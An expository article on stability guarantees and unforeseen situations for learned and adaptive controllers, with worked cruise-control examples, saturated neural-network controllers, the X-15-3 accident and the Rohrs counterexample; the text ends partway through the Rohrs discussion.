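# Bounded-input bounded-output stability and the handling of unforeseen situations as tests of robustness for machine-learning controllers

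## What a stability guarantee and an unforeseen situation are

A controller is a device or program that measures a physical system and sends it commands, many times a second, to keep it doing a task. Examples include thermostats, autopilots and cruise control. Engineers traditionally write the rule for choosing these commands themselves, often as a short formula. A learned controller gets its rule from data or from trial and error. The rule is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets.

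A machine-learning controller can be called robust in two senses. Control theorists mean that disturbances of limited size cause only errors of limited size, which can be proved mathematically. For safety engineers, a robust system stays acceptably safe in situations that nobody listed beforehand. How far a proof of the first kind of robustness supports the second depends on what the proof assumes.

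### The feedback loop

In cruise control, the driver sets a target speed, such as 100 km/h. The car is the *plant*, the control engineer's name for the physical system being controlled. A sensor measures the speed, and the controller compares the measurement with the target and sets the throttle. Hills and gusts of wind are *disturbances*, influences on the plant that the controller does not set. The throttle changes the speed, the speed changes the next measurement, and the measurement changes the next throttle command. The plant and controller, connected in this circle, form the *closed loop*.

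Most of the difficulty of control comes from that feedback loop. LibreTexts' *The Stability Problem* attributes this difficulty to delay. A correction takes time to show up in the measured error, so a controller that reacts strongly keeps correcting for too long and overshoots. If each overshoot is larger than the error before it, the corrections drive the system away from its target.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, describes the control loop with two equations. The next state of the plant is x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where x is the state (here the speed), u the command, w the disturbance and k the time step. The command is u(k) = π(x(k), r(k)), where r is the target and π is the controller, or *policy*. A neural network most often serves as π. It can also serve as f, a learned model of the plant from which an engineer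 derives a controller, or it can turn camera images into measurements for the controller.

Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, without a model of the plant. In their table of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic", so any guarantee has to come from structure that the designer adds or from an analysis of the finished network. The closed loop also worsens an old weakness of learning, because the policy's commands determine which states the plant visits next. A small mistake can therefore carry the system to states that the training data barely cover. Their tutorial describes this *distribution shift* as a key challenge for policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings.

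### Bounded input, bounded output

A system has *bounded-input bounded-output* (BIBO) stability if every input signal of limited size produces an output signal of limited size. The idea was common by the 1960s. *A Condition for the L∞-Stability of Feedback Systems* (1964), a Bell Laboratories paper, notes that "stable" often means this in the control literature, with the condition that it hold from any starting state. *A Note on BIBO Stability* (Unser, 2020) gives a slightly stricter version, which requires a single constant C such that, for every input, the peak of the output is at most C times the peak of the input.

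Some invented round numbers make this concrete. Let y be the speed the car is missing, in metres per second. Left alone on a level road, the car loses a deviation slowly through drag, at a rate of 0.1y. The controller adds 0.4 m/s² of acceleration for every m/s of missing speed. A hill takes away d m/s². Together:

y′ = −0.1y − 0.4y + d = −0.5y + d

This system is linear (the responses to two inputs simply add up) and time-invariant (the same hill has the same effect tomorrow). Its *impulse response* h(t) describes what remains, t seconds later, of a single short kick of unit strength. Here h(t) = e^(−0.5t), so a kick has faded to about 37 percent after two seconds. Any disturbance is a series of small kicks, and the output at any moment is the sum of what is left of them. If no kick exceeds a size D, the sum cannot exceed D times the area under |h(t)|. That gives the standard test: the system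 is BIBO stable if and only if its impulse response is absolutely integrable, meaning that

∫ |h(t)| dt < ∞

For the cruise control, the area is 1/0.5 = 2. A 6 percent hill slows the car by about 0.6 m/s², so on any sequence of such hills the car never falls more than 1.2 m/s (a little over 4 km/h) below a speed it has already reached. The bound is exact. Unser constructs an input that reaches it by choosing, at every past moment, the sign that moves the output furthest. For this car, that input is a long, steady hill.

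Now suppose someone has wired the controller backwards, so it eases off the throttle when the car slows down. The equation becomes y′ = −0.1y + 0.4y + d = 0.3y + d, and the impulse response is e^(0.3t). The area under it up to time T is (e^(0.3T) − 1)/0.3, which grows without limit. On the same hill, the speed lost after time t is 2(e^(0.3t) − 1), so a car that started at 100 km/h stops after nine seconds in this model. *Stability Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with electrical circuits. An ordinary resistor drains energy from a circuit, so a disturbance dies away, while a "negative resistor" feeds energy in and makes the disturbance grow.

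Taken literally, the integral test excludes a stable system that passes its input through unchanged, because the system's impulse response is an infinitely narrow spike and not an ordinary function. Unser revises the theorem to cover this case. The test also gives only a yes or no, which, as the 2020 stability analysis points out, does not measure how close a stable system is to instability.

### Gain, and why stable parts can make an unstable loop

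The constant 2 in the cruise-control example is the system's *gain*, the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal passing through it. A signal's size can mean its peak, as here, or its total energy, and the gain may differ between the two. Gains are useful because they let us draw conclusions about a loop from rough facts about its parts.

Such facts are necessary because, as Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) note in *Input–Output Stability*, a feedback loop can be stable when its components are unstable, and unstable when they are stable. The miswired cruise control is an example of the second case. The car alone is stable and the controller only multiplies by 0.4, but the loop is unstable.

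Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, gave a sufficient condition for stability that requires neither linearity nor time invariance. Under this *small-gain theorem*, the closed loop is stable if both parts of the loop have finite gain and the product of their gains is below one. Each trip around the loop multiplies the disturbance by at most that product, so the total is bounded by a convergent geometric series. With gains of 2 and 0.4, a disturbance of size 1 returns at a size of at most 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.512, and all the terms, including the original disturbance, sum to at most 5.

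The theorem is conservative. The car without its controller has a gain of 1/0.1 = 10, and the controller has a gain of 0.4, so their product is 4. The theorem therefore cannot show that the cruise control is stable, even though it works well. This is because the theorem uses only the sizes of signals, and a controller wired with the wrong sign has the same gain as the correct one. To pass, the controller's gain would have to stay below 0.1, which is weak enough to be harmless even with the wrong sign.

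Still, a rough fact may be all that anyone has about a neural network. Its formula is far too long to study by eye, but an upper bound on how strongly its output reacts to its input can sometimes be found. The theorem also allows for some *unmodelled dynamics*, the behaviour of the real plant that the designer's model leaves out, up to a stated limit. Teel and colleagues take a controller designed as if its commands took effect at once, and then add an actuator that lags. If γ₁ is the gain from actuator error to the rate at which the designed command changes, and γ₂ is the gain of the actuator's own dynamics, the loop remains stable as long as the time scale of the lag is below 1/(γ₁γ₂).

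### Lyapunov functions and input-to-state stability

For linear systems the various notions of stability largely coincide. For nonlinear ones they come apart, and a loop with a neural network in it is nearly always nonlinear. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, uses this system as a warning:

x′ = −x + (x² + 1)u

With no disturbance (u = 0), the state x decays to zero from any starting point. With a constant disturbance of u = 1, it diverges to infinity, taking about 2.4 units of time if it starts from zero. Even a disturbance that fades to zero can make the state grow without bound. For example, if u = 1/√(2t + 2) and the state starts at √2, then x = √(2t + 2). A designer who tested this loop only without a disturbance would not find these failures.

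At a constant push of u = 0.4, the state settles at a resting point of 0.5 from any start below x = 2 and goes to infinity from any start above 2. The set of starting states from which a loop returns to its target is its *region of attraction*. The steady push has shrunk this region from the whole line to the states below 2. Above u = 0.5 there is no resting point.

Solving the equations is hopeless for a neural network, so stability is usually proved with a *Lyapunov function*. This is an energy-like quantity V(x) that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and steadily decreasing as the closed loop runs. Similarly, one can know that a marble in a bowl will come to rest at the bottom without calculating its path. For the cruise control, V = y² works because on a level road V′ = 2y·(−0.5y) = −y², which is negative whenever there is any deviation. The method is attractive for learned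 controllers because a computer can attempt to check that V decreases at each state in a region, without following trajectories into the future.

A trajectory can leave a box even if V decreases everywhere inside it, and nothing is known about what happens outside. The guarantee therefore covers a smaller set, of the form V(x) ≤ c, that lies wholly within the box. This set is part of the region of attraction, which may be much larger.

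A plain Lyapunov function covers the undisturbed loop, which Sontag's example shows to be too little. Sontag (1989), in *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization*, proposed a definition of BIBO stability in Lyapunov's terms, and from it grew *input-to-state stability*, or ISS. A loop has this property if, for every starting state and every bounded disturbance w,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far)

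The left side is the distance from the target at time t. The first term on the right, β, limits the effect of the starting state. It is larger for a worse start and shrinks to zero over time. The second term, γ, limits the lasting effect of the disturbance. It is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the largest disturbance up to that moment, so it acts as a gain, though not necessarily a proportional one. For the cruise control, β is |y(0)|·e^(−0.5t) and γ is 2|d|. A car that reaches a 6 percent hill 5 m/s too slow is at most 1.9 m/s too slow after four seconds and about 1.2 m/s after ten.

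To prove ISS, one again looks for an energy-like function, which may now rise, but only by an amount that the disturbance accounts for. On a hill, the squared deviation y² has derivative −y² + 2yd, where d is the disturbance. This is negative whenever |y| exceeds 2|d|, so the deviation keeps shrinking until it is within twice the disturbance. Sontag's example, in which a controller stabilises the plant x′ = x + (x² + 1)u by cancelling the nonlinear part exactly, can also be fixed. Adding −x to the command gives the closed loop a restoring term of −x³, which outgrows the effect of the disturbance because that effect grows only as x², so no bounded disturbance can make the state grow without limit.

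Schoellig and colleagues use ISS as their working notion of robust stability for learned control, and they include the plant model's error in w, along with the wind and the hills. A learned model is always somewhat wrong, but the proof still holds if the error stays below the assumed bound. That bound comes from data or physical knowledge, and the stability proof cannot show whether it is correct.

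### Stable is not the same as safe

A stability guarantee limits the response, but the limit may be too large to be useful. For example, a bridge that sways by at most ten metres has a bounded response. Sontag acknowledges in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* that the theory concerns whether suitable gains exist, not what their values are.

*Safety*, in control theory, means that the system stays within permitted limits at all times. If the cruise control's permitted deviation is 1 m/s, the loop above is stable but unsafe on a 6 percent hill. A system can also be within its limits now but unable to stay there. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a wall 40 metres away will hit it whatever the controller commands, because brakes that deliver 8 m/s² need 56 metres to stop the car.

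A set of states is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside it. If such a set lies within the permitted limits, every start in it is safe. To find one, we check that the controller pulls back at least as hard as the disturbance can push at the edges of the set. At y = 1.2 the cruise control pulls back at 0.6 m/s², which is as hard as a 6 percent hill can push, so the set of deviations up to 1.2 m/s is forward invariant for hills of up to 6 percent. For the stricter limit of 1 m/s, the pull at the edge is only 0.5 m/s², and the set is invariant for hills of up to about 5 percent. Safety filters use the same reasoning and alter a learned controller's command when it would take the plant out of such a set.

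### The safety engineer's meaning

All of this concerns disturbances whose size someone has specified. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of how machine-learning researchers use the word "robust", Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue that a claim of robustness is incomplete until it names four things: what is to stay stable (the target), what may change (the modifier), how far it may change (the domain), and how much change in the target is acceptable (the tolerance). The two professional meanings of "robust" can be compared on these four points.

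| | Control theory | Safety engineering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | distance of the state from its set value | freedom from unacceptable harm |
| Modifier | a disturbance signal | the situation in which the system finds itself |
| Domain | every signal up to a stated size | whatever happens in use, including what nobody listed |
| Tolerance | the bound γ | a level of risk that society or a regulator accepts |

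The safety engineer's notion of robustness, in the third row, deliberately leaves the range of situations unspecified, and Freiesleben and Grote remark that such a notion is hard to put into practice. An *unforeseen situation* is one that the designers did not identify before deployment. They cannot list such situations, so they cannot prove anything about each of them, and standards for road vehicles such as ISO 21448 have to address them by means other than proof.

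"Unseen" therefore needs dividing up, and cruise control will serve once more.

Suppose first that nobody tested the car on a 3.7 percent hill. This is *a new value within the assumed range*, the case where a proof is most useful. The bound of 1.2 m/s holds for every sequence of hills up to 6 percent, while a test programme can only sample these sequences because there are infinitely many. Without a proof, a neural network may behave well at two training points and badly between them.

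A 12 percent hill is *a value outside the assumed range*. It reduces the car's acceleration by about 1.2 m/s². If the equation still holds, the car falls 2.4 m/s short of its target speed, which is twice as bad but not catastrophic. But the equation may not hold, because the engine may already be at full power. Sontag's example shows how abrupt the change can be. Starting from zero, a steady push of 0.4 leaves the state at 0.5, while a steady push of 0.6 sends it to infinity. A proof that covers only the assumed range doesn't establish which of these will happen once the disturbance goes beyond it.

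*A new kind of situation* is one that changes the plant or the task. On ice, the driven wheels spin, so more throttle no longer means more speed, and a sensor that counts wheel turns reports a speed that the car does not have. The equation is then false. If a lorry is standing across the lane on a dry, level road, the equation is still true and every signal is within its range, but the cruise control holds 100 km/h until the car hits the lorry. The loop is working, but holding the speed has become the wrong task. No bound on y will reveal this, because the lorry does not appear in the equations.

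These categories depend on what the designers wrote down. Freiesleben and Grote cite a network that matched certified ophthalmologists at grading retinal photographs but, in a field study in Thailand, could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. If the designers had stated a range for brightness, the poor lighting would be a value outside that range; otherwise it looks more like a new kind of situation. Designers often leave the range unstated for networks, because training data has no clear boundary and an input can combine ordinary values in a way that no training example did. Engineers call an input unlike the training data *out-of-distribution*, even if no single measurement is extreme.

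There is a good argument that stability proofs cover more unforeseen situations than this suggests, because a proof limits the size of an effect whatever its cause. If a trailer doubles the mass of the car, and we ignore the trailer's own drag, the equation becomes y′ = −0.25y + d. The 6 percent hill now slows the car by 2.4 m/s instead of 1.2, but the loop is still stable, even if the designer never thought of trailers. Robust control owes much of its success to this. But somebody must know that the effect fits within the bound, and nobody can have checked that for a situation nobody has imagined. The argument also applies only to changes in the plant, so it does not help with the lorry.

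We can then ask whether a method covers new values within the assumed range, values beyond that range, or situations that change the plant or the task. This question applies equally to a proof, an exhaustive check of a network's inputs, a monitor with a backup controller, or several hundred million miles of driving.

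## A worked example: one bounded controller on a stable and an unstable system

Every motor, valve and heater has a largest output, so a controller's commands need a limit. This limit is easy to build into a neural network. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) passes the network's output through tanh, an S-shaped function whose values always lie between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by the largest command that the motors accept. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use Hardtanh, which rises in a straight line and is flat at both ends. Either way, the command stays within its limit for any measurement and any values of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), even before training. The alternative is to penalise excessive commands during training and verify the limit afterwards. Hu, Liu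 and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, reject this because it adds a lot of work to verification and makes training less focused on stability.

Engineers call a command that has reached its limit *saturated*. A network with such an output layer is bounded by construction, but whether the closed loop is also bounded depends on the plant. A small example shows this. Let the plant's state be a single number x with a target of 0, let the command u stay between -1 and 1, and let d be the disturbance. The numbers have no units.

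### A plant that settles by itself

The first plant is

x′ = −x + u + d

Left alone, x decays to zero, as a cup of coffee cools to room temperature. If d never exceeds D in size, the network and the disturbance together push with a strength of at most 1 + D. Solving the equation for the worst case gives

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|·e^(−t) + (1 + D)(1 − e^(−t))

With D = 0.5 and a start at x = 10, the state is within 1.56 of zero after five units of time, and the bound then falls toward 1.5. Sontag gives a bound of this kind for every stable linear system. The bound depends only on the limit on the network's output, not on how the network behaves within that limit.

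An untrained network with random weights therefore passes the BIBO test. Suppose the disturbance stays at 0.5. A good controller applies u = −0.5 and holds the state at 0. Without a controller, the state settles at 0.5. A useless network that always outputs +1 drives the state to 1.5, three times as far from 0 as with no controller. All three cases pass, so the test doesn't measure how well a controller does its task.

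The useless network fails Unser's stricter definition, which allows the output to be at most a fixed multiple of the input. It drives the state to 1 even with no disturbance, and no multiple of zero is 1. Designers can prevent this fault. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) uses only networks without constant terms, so that the controller cannot shift the resting point, and Hu and colleagues subtract the network's output at the target. But a network with the wrong sign, such as u = tanh(5x), outputs zero at the target and still drives the state to almost 1 after the slightest disturbance, so it fails the stricter test even though it passes the looser one.

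A stable plant is nonetheless convenient for learning. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) starts from a plant that is stable, or that another controller has already stabilised, and uses networks that are stable for any choice of weights. The loop then stays stable however good or bad the controller is, even if training stops early.

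A bounded network guarantees a bounded loop only if the plant is stable in the sense that its state stays bounded under every bounded input. Returning to zero when left alone is not enough. Sontag gives the example x′ = −arctan(x) + u, which returns to zero from every starting state when u = 0. Its pull towards zero never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. If the network's output is stuck at 1 and a disturbance adds 0.6, the total of 1.6 exceeds the pull at every state, and x grows without limit.

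### A plant that runs away by itself

Now change one sign:

x′ = x + u + d

Without control or disturbance, any deviation doubles every 0.69 units of time, like the lean of a broomstick balanced on a palm. The controller is u = −3x, limited to values between −1 and 1, which a network with a single Hardtanh unit can compute exactly. Between x = −1/3 and x = 1/3, the command is within its limits and the loop is x′ = −2x + d, which pulls x back towards the target. Above x = 1/3, the command stays at −1 and the loop is x′ = x − 1 + d.

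Without a disturbance, x − 1 is negative below x = 1 and positive above it, so the state recovers only from starts with |x| below 1. It returns from 0.9, but from 1.1 it follows x = 1 + 0.1e^t and reaches 15.8 after five units of time. Recovery is slower from starts near the edge. The state takes 1.9 units of time to fall to 1/3 from 0.9, and 6.5 from 0.999. No single rate of decay holds across the whole region of attraction. *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls* (2019) notes that this is true in general of regions that do not include every state.

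A constant disturbance of d = 0.5 moves the resting point to 0.25, where −2x + 0.5 is zero. It also moves the upper edge of the region from 1 to 0.5. A loop that starts at x = 0 settles at 0.25, while one that starts at 0.6 diverges. As d grows, the resting point rises and the edge falls, until they meet at x = 1/3 when d is 2/3. Any larger constant disturbance makes the state diverge even from 0.

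| Constant disturbance d | From x = 0, the state | The state runs away upwards from any start above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | stays at 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | settles at 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | settles at 0.325 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | runs away | −1.7 |

A bounded network therefore need not give a BIBO-stable loop, and better training helps only a little. With u = −kx in place of −3x, the largest constant disturbance that the loop can withstand from x = 0 is 1 − 1/k, so increasing the slope from 3 to 10 raises this threshold from 0.67 to 0.9. The threshold can never exceed 1, because a disturbance of 1.1, for example, moves the state away from zero even against the full command. The full command is also too small to bring the state back from beyond 1, whichever network produces it. No controller with this command limit can give a BIBO-stable loop on this plant.

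Stein (2003), the printed text of the 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, gives this as one of three basic facts about unstable plants. If deviations in some direction of a linear plant grow, they do so at a rate proportional to their size, but the correction is limited, so a large enough deviation always keeps growing. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) has a corresponding theorem that if a system's free dynamics are unstable, no control with a finite limit can exponentially stabilise it from every initial state.

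Stein's argument also covers limits on how fast a command can change. He simulated the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that was unstable without its controls. The simulated aircraft responded as designed to small commands. Larger commands drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and a very small further increase then made the aircraft diverge. A prototype of the Saab Gripen fighter, also unstable by design, crashed on landing in February 1989. The official conclusions were still pending when Stein spoke, but he cites media reports that the aircraft crashed because its control laws became unstable when the surfaces reached their rate limits.

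Stability proofs exist for unstable plants controlled by saturated networks, but they cover a bounded region. Hu and colleagues trained a network to hold an iron ball beneath an electromagnet, a system that is unstable without control. The tanh layer kept the voltage within its limit, but stability needed a separate proof. That proof covered air gaps within about 20% of the target value and similarly limited ranges of the ball's momentum and the coil's magnetic flux.

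### Four limits of a stability guarantee

A stability proof can be free of errors and the system can still fail, in four ways.

*The bound may be too loose to matter.* If the first plant must stay within 0.5 of its target, a guarantee of 1.5 is useless. Cutting the command limit from 1 to 0.1 lowers the bound to 0.6, but it also leaves the controller too weak to correct much, and on the unstable plant it would shrink the region of attraction to states within 0.1 of the target. It is usually better to use some knowledge of what the network does. If the network computes −3x cut off at 1, the stable plant obeys x′ = −4x + d near its target, and the lasting part of its ISS bound is D/4 for disturbances up to 4/3. For D = 0.5 that is 0.125, a twelfth of the bound that follows from the output layer alone. The untrained network has no such bound, so a tight ISS proof does provide some information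 about the task.

*The input may exceed the assumed size.* On the unstable plant, a proof for constant disturbances up to 0.65 is correct but doesn't show that the controller fails at 0.7. Safety proofs have the same limitation. In *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023), the guarantee no longer holds once the disturbance is large enough to violate the assumed condition. Engineers can control some inputs. In *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988) filter the reference signals, which are the commands the loop is meant to follow, and the loop works as designed while these signals are small. Such a filter cannot reduce an external disturbance like a gust of wind. Stein therefore also asks engineers to verify that the worst external disturbance cannot push the loop out of its region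 of attraction, which requires knowing what the worst disturbance is. A stronger actuator can change how large a disturbance the loop tolerates, but a sharper proof cannot remove the limit.

*A bounded response may still be unsafe.* Take the unstable plant with no disturbance, but let its sensor read 0.4 too high. The command is now −3(x + 0.4), still cut off at 1, and near its resting point the loop is

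x′ = x − 3(x + 0.4) = −2x − 1.2

The state settles at −0.6, so the response is bounded. If there is a wall at −0.5, the state hits it after 0.9 units of time. The measurements look normal because the sensor's reading falls smoothly from 0.4 to −0.1, and the controller handles all values in that range well when the sensor is working.

Checking for an invariant set would have exposed the problem. At the wall, the drift is 0.5. With a correct sensor, the controller pushes back with its full strength of 1 and the state turns around, but with the faulty one it pushes back with only 0.3 and the state crosses the wall. Zhao and colleagues use a check of this kind to prove safety. Their *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that is at most zero at every permitted start, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing wherever it equals zero, so no trajectory from a permitted start can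 reach an unsafe state. For this wall and a matching one at +0.5, B = x² − 0.25 meets these conditions only with the correct sensor. The certificate doesn't guarantee good performance. Their learned controllers usually respected the safety limits but could be poor at holding the car or other plant steady.

Such a proof can allow for bounded errors. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) defines *input-to-state safety*, under which a disturbance may push the state out of the original safe set, but only into a slightly larger set that grows with the disturbance. In the example, a constant sensor error of size e moves the resting point by 1.5e, as long as e stays below 2/3. A designer who expects errors of up to 0.4 can work out beforehand that either the wall must be more than 0.6 away or the sensor error must be below 1/3.

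The designer could also make the controller steeper. With u = −10x, the same faulty sensor leaves the state at −0.44, just short of the wall. But a steeper controller tolerates less delay. The loop with slope 3 stays stable if commands take effect up to about 0.44 units of time late, and the loop with slope 10 only up to about 0.15. The steeper slope therefore improves the calculated bound but makes the loop depend more on the model being right.

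*The plant may differ from the model.* Suppose the real plant is x′ = 4x + u. With u = −3x, the loop becomes x′ = x, and every deviation grows, however small. The controller no longer stabilises the plant, although the proof for the original plant is still correct. A network with slope 5 and the same command limit would have stabilised the new plant from any start within 0.25 of the target, so the actuator was strong enough.

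Smaller differences reduce the loop's safety margins before they make it unstable. If the plant is x′ = 2x + u + d, the region of attraction shrinks from |x| < 1 to |x| < 0.5, and the largest constant disturbance the loop can withstand when it starts at x = 0 falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Tests with small deviations would still show a stable loop. The X-29 went through a change of this kind on every supersonic flight. According to Stein, it was slightly unstable above the speed of sound and far more unstable below it, where a deviation could double in about 0.12 seconds.

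*Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) trains a controller that is guaranteed to stabilise a neural-network model of the plant, but not necessarily the plant itself. The designers added a reward for stability to compensate. The true plant was also stable in their experiment, which is encouraging but does not guarantee stability.

Hu and colleagues go further and require the Lyapunov function to decrease for every model that fits the recorded data, given a limit on the errors in those data. This covers many wrong values of the model's coefficients. The proof still assumes that the true dynamics are a combination of functions from a list the designer wrote. The list may include unnecessary functions, but the proof does not cover effects missing from it.

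## Adaptive controllers: the X-15 accident, the Rohrs counterexample and NASA's neural-network F-15

An *adaptive controller* changes its own parameters while it runs, using the errors it measures, so the designer need not guess the slope that a plant such as x′ = 4x + u requires. A very simple one is

u = −kx, k′ = x²

The slope k rises whenever the state is not zero. Suppose the plant is x′ = ax + u, with a unknown and no limit on the command. A Lyapunov function for the state and the slope together is V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/2. Its derivative is −x², so the state returns to zero whatever a is. If a = 4 and the system starts at x = 1 and k = 3, the state first grows to 1.41, then shrinks once the slope passes 4. The slope settles at 5.41.

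The designer needs to know the form of the equation and the direction in which the command acts, but not the value of a. This suits aircraft, because the force from a control surface depends on air density and the square of the airspeed, both of which can change a great deal in one flight.

### How the X-15's controller adapted

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that dropped from under the wing of a B-52 bomber and flew to more than 350,000 feet (107 km). The pressure of the oncoming air, which determines how strongly the control surfaces can turn the plane, ranged from almost zero to about 90 kilopascals. NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15s between 1959 and 1968, and the third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

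NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 worked. A small circuit, the *reference model*, calculated how quickly an ideal aircraft would pitch or roll in response to the pilot's stick. The MH-96 multiplied the difference between this rate and the measured one by a gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly. A high gain reduces the effect of differences between aircraft. If the gain around the whole loop is 20, the aircraft achieves 20/21 of the commanded motion, or 95 percent. If thinner air then halves the effect of the surfaces, the loop gain falls to 10 and the aircraft still achieves 10/11, or 91 percent.

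The loop oscillates if the gain is too high, and the highest usable gain changed throughout the flight. The MH-96 found this value by raising the gain until a small, steady oscillation began, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. It therefore did not need air-pressure measurements or an accurate model of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

The X-15's adaptive controller worked well for most of its 65 flights, especially on re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. The aircraft handled the same after ground crews fitted a distorted stabiliser and, at another time, coated one stabiliser with half an inch of heat-shield material. The controller compensated for both changes, although its designers had not planned for either one specifically.

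The adaptive controller's weakness was that it adjusted its gain using only the size of one oscillation. Electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could register as oscillation and lower the gain when the pilot needed it most. Large commands could saturate the electronics and mask the real oscillation, so that the gain rose past its safe limit. The actuators could move the surfaces at no more than 26 degrees per second. When the commands exceeded that rate, the surfaces lagged behind, and the lag kept the oscillation going. NASA records two flights on which this left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and the pitch commands were using all of their available motion.

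### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 with a new probe in its right wingtip pod. Engineers had flown this experiment at lower altitudes without trouble and, according to NASA, assumed it would be acceptable in all flight conditions. They did not know that its commercial motor contained a high-voltage part. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that the motor began to arc one minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.

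Warning lights for the flight computer and the instruments came on, and Adams reported them. He also switched his main attitude instrument to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. While he rocked the wings for an experiment, he banked further than planned and the nose began drifting slowly to the right. He then lost the automatic pitch and roll damping. Ground control acknowledged the faults but did not stop the mission. It told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

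The attitude instrument did not show which mode it was in. When Adams took direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, his inputs were more consistent with the normal mode than with the precision mode, and he did not correct the drift. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) put the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

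After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation of steady size, and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

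The adaptive controller probably removed the last chance of recovery, although it did not start this chain of events. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the structural loads from the limit cycle. Adams was supposed to switch the MH-96 off when he took manual control but apparently forgot, and they judge that switching it off would probably have prevented the limit cycle. They also think it very likely that the aircraft could have been recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. The later analysis found no evidence that spatial disorientation, which the accident board had speculated Adams suffered from, affected him during the climb or the experiments.

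The control surfaces stayed within their limits during the limit cycle, so the controller would have passed a test for bounded commands throughout. The MH-96 was built for large changes in air density and aerodynamics, and it handled them, but an arcing motor that disrupted several systems and the pilot's instruments at once was a new kind of situation.

### A redesigned controller in simulation

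In the 2008 paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether the X-15 would have survived with a modern adaptive controller. They built a nonlinear computer model of the aircraft and reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions. At 80 seconds into the simulated flight, they removed 80 percent of the effectiveness of one of the two surfaces that control pitch and roll.

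The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the adaptive gain began to oscillate. This resembles the accident, except that the wing-rocking manoeuvre stayed within its limits and the simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin.

Their replacement combines a conventional controller, designed separately for ten points along the planned flight path, with adaptive parameters that correct it. It accounts for the actuator limits, so the parameters do not respond to errors that arise only because a control surface cannot move any further. It also has a term that pulls the parameters back when they grow too large. With the same failure, the aircraft completed its flight, even though the damaged surface was effectively limited to 6 degrees instead of 30.

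Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* with a controller of the same general type, and concluded that with it all of the X-15's flights would have ended safely. That conclusion is too strong. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of control power, but in NASA's account the disturbance corrupted computers and instruments and didn't disable a control surface. Their model also treats the motion sensors as perfect and replaces the pilot with a simple automatic controller, so it includes neither a misleading display nor a person who could misread it. The simulation is decent evidence that, on that flight path, the new design tolerates a severe loss of control power and the reconstructed MH-96 does not.

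Simulation can also miss a failure that its own equations contain, because it shows only the cases somebody runs. NASA analyzed the limit cycle with an older pencil-and-paper technique, the *describing function*, which estimates how strongly a nonlinear part, such as a rate-limited actuator, passes on an oscillation of a given size. Engineers can then solve for the sizes and frequencies at which the oscillation sustains itself. Jeb Orr, who worked on the analysis, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case.

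### The Rohrs counterexample

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved stability for a newer family of adaptive controllers, which adjust several parameters at once to make the plant follow a reference model. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these controllers could still become unstable on an ordinary plant with an ordinary disturbance. They had presented the argument at conferences from 1982, and control engineers call the example the *Rohrs counterexample*.

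The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the designer knows the plant's *relative degree*, the number of poles minus the number of zeros in its transfer function, which describes how the plant responds to signals of every frequency. The relative degree is roughly the number of lags between the command and the output that nothing in the plant cancels. Each lag can delay a fast oscillation by up to 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle. Real plants have further small lags in their actuators, sensors and structure, and nobody can list them all.

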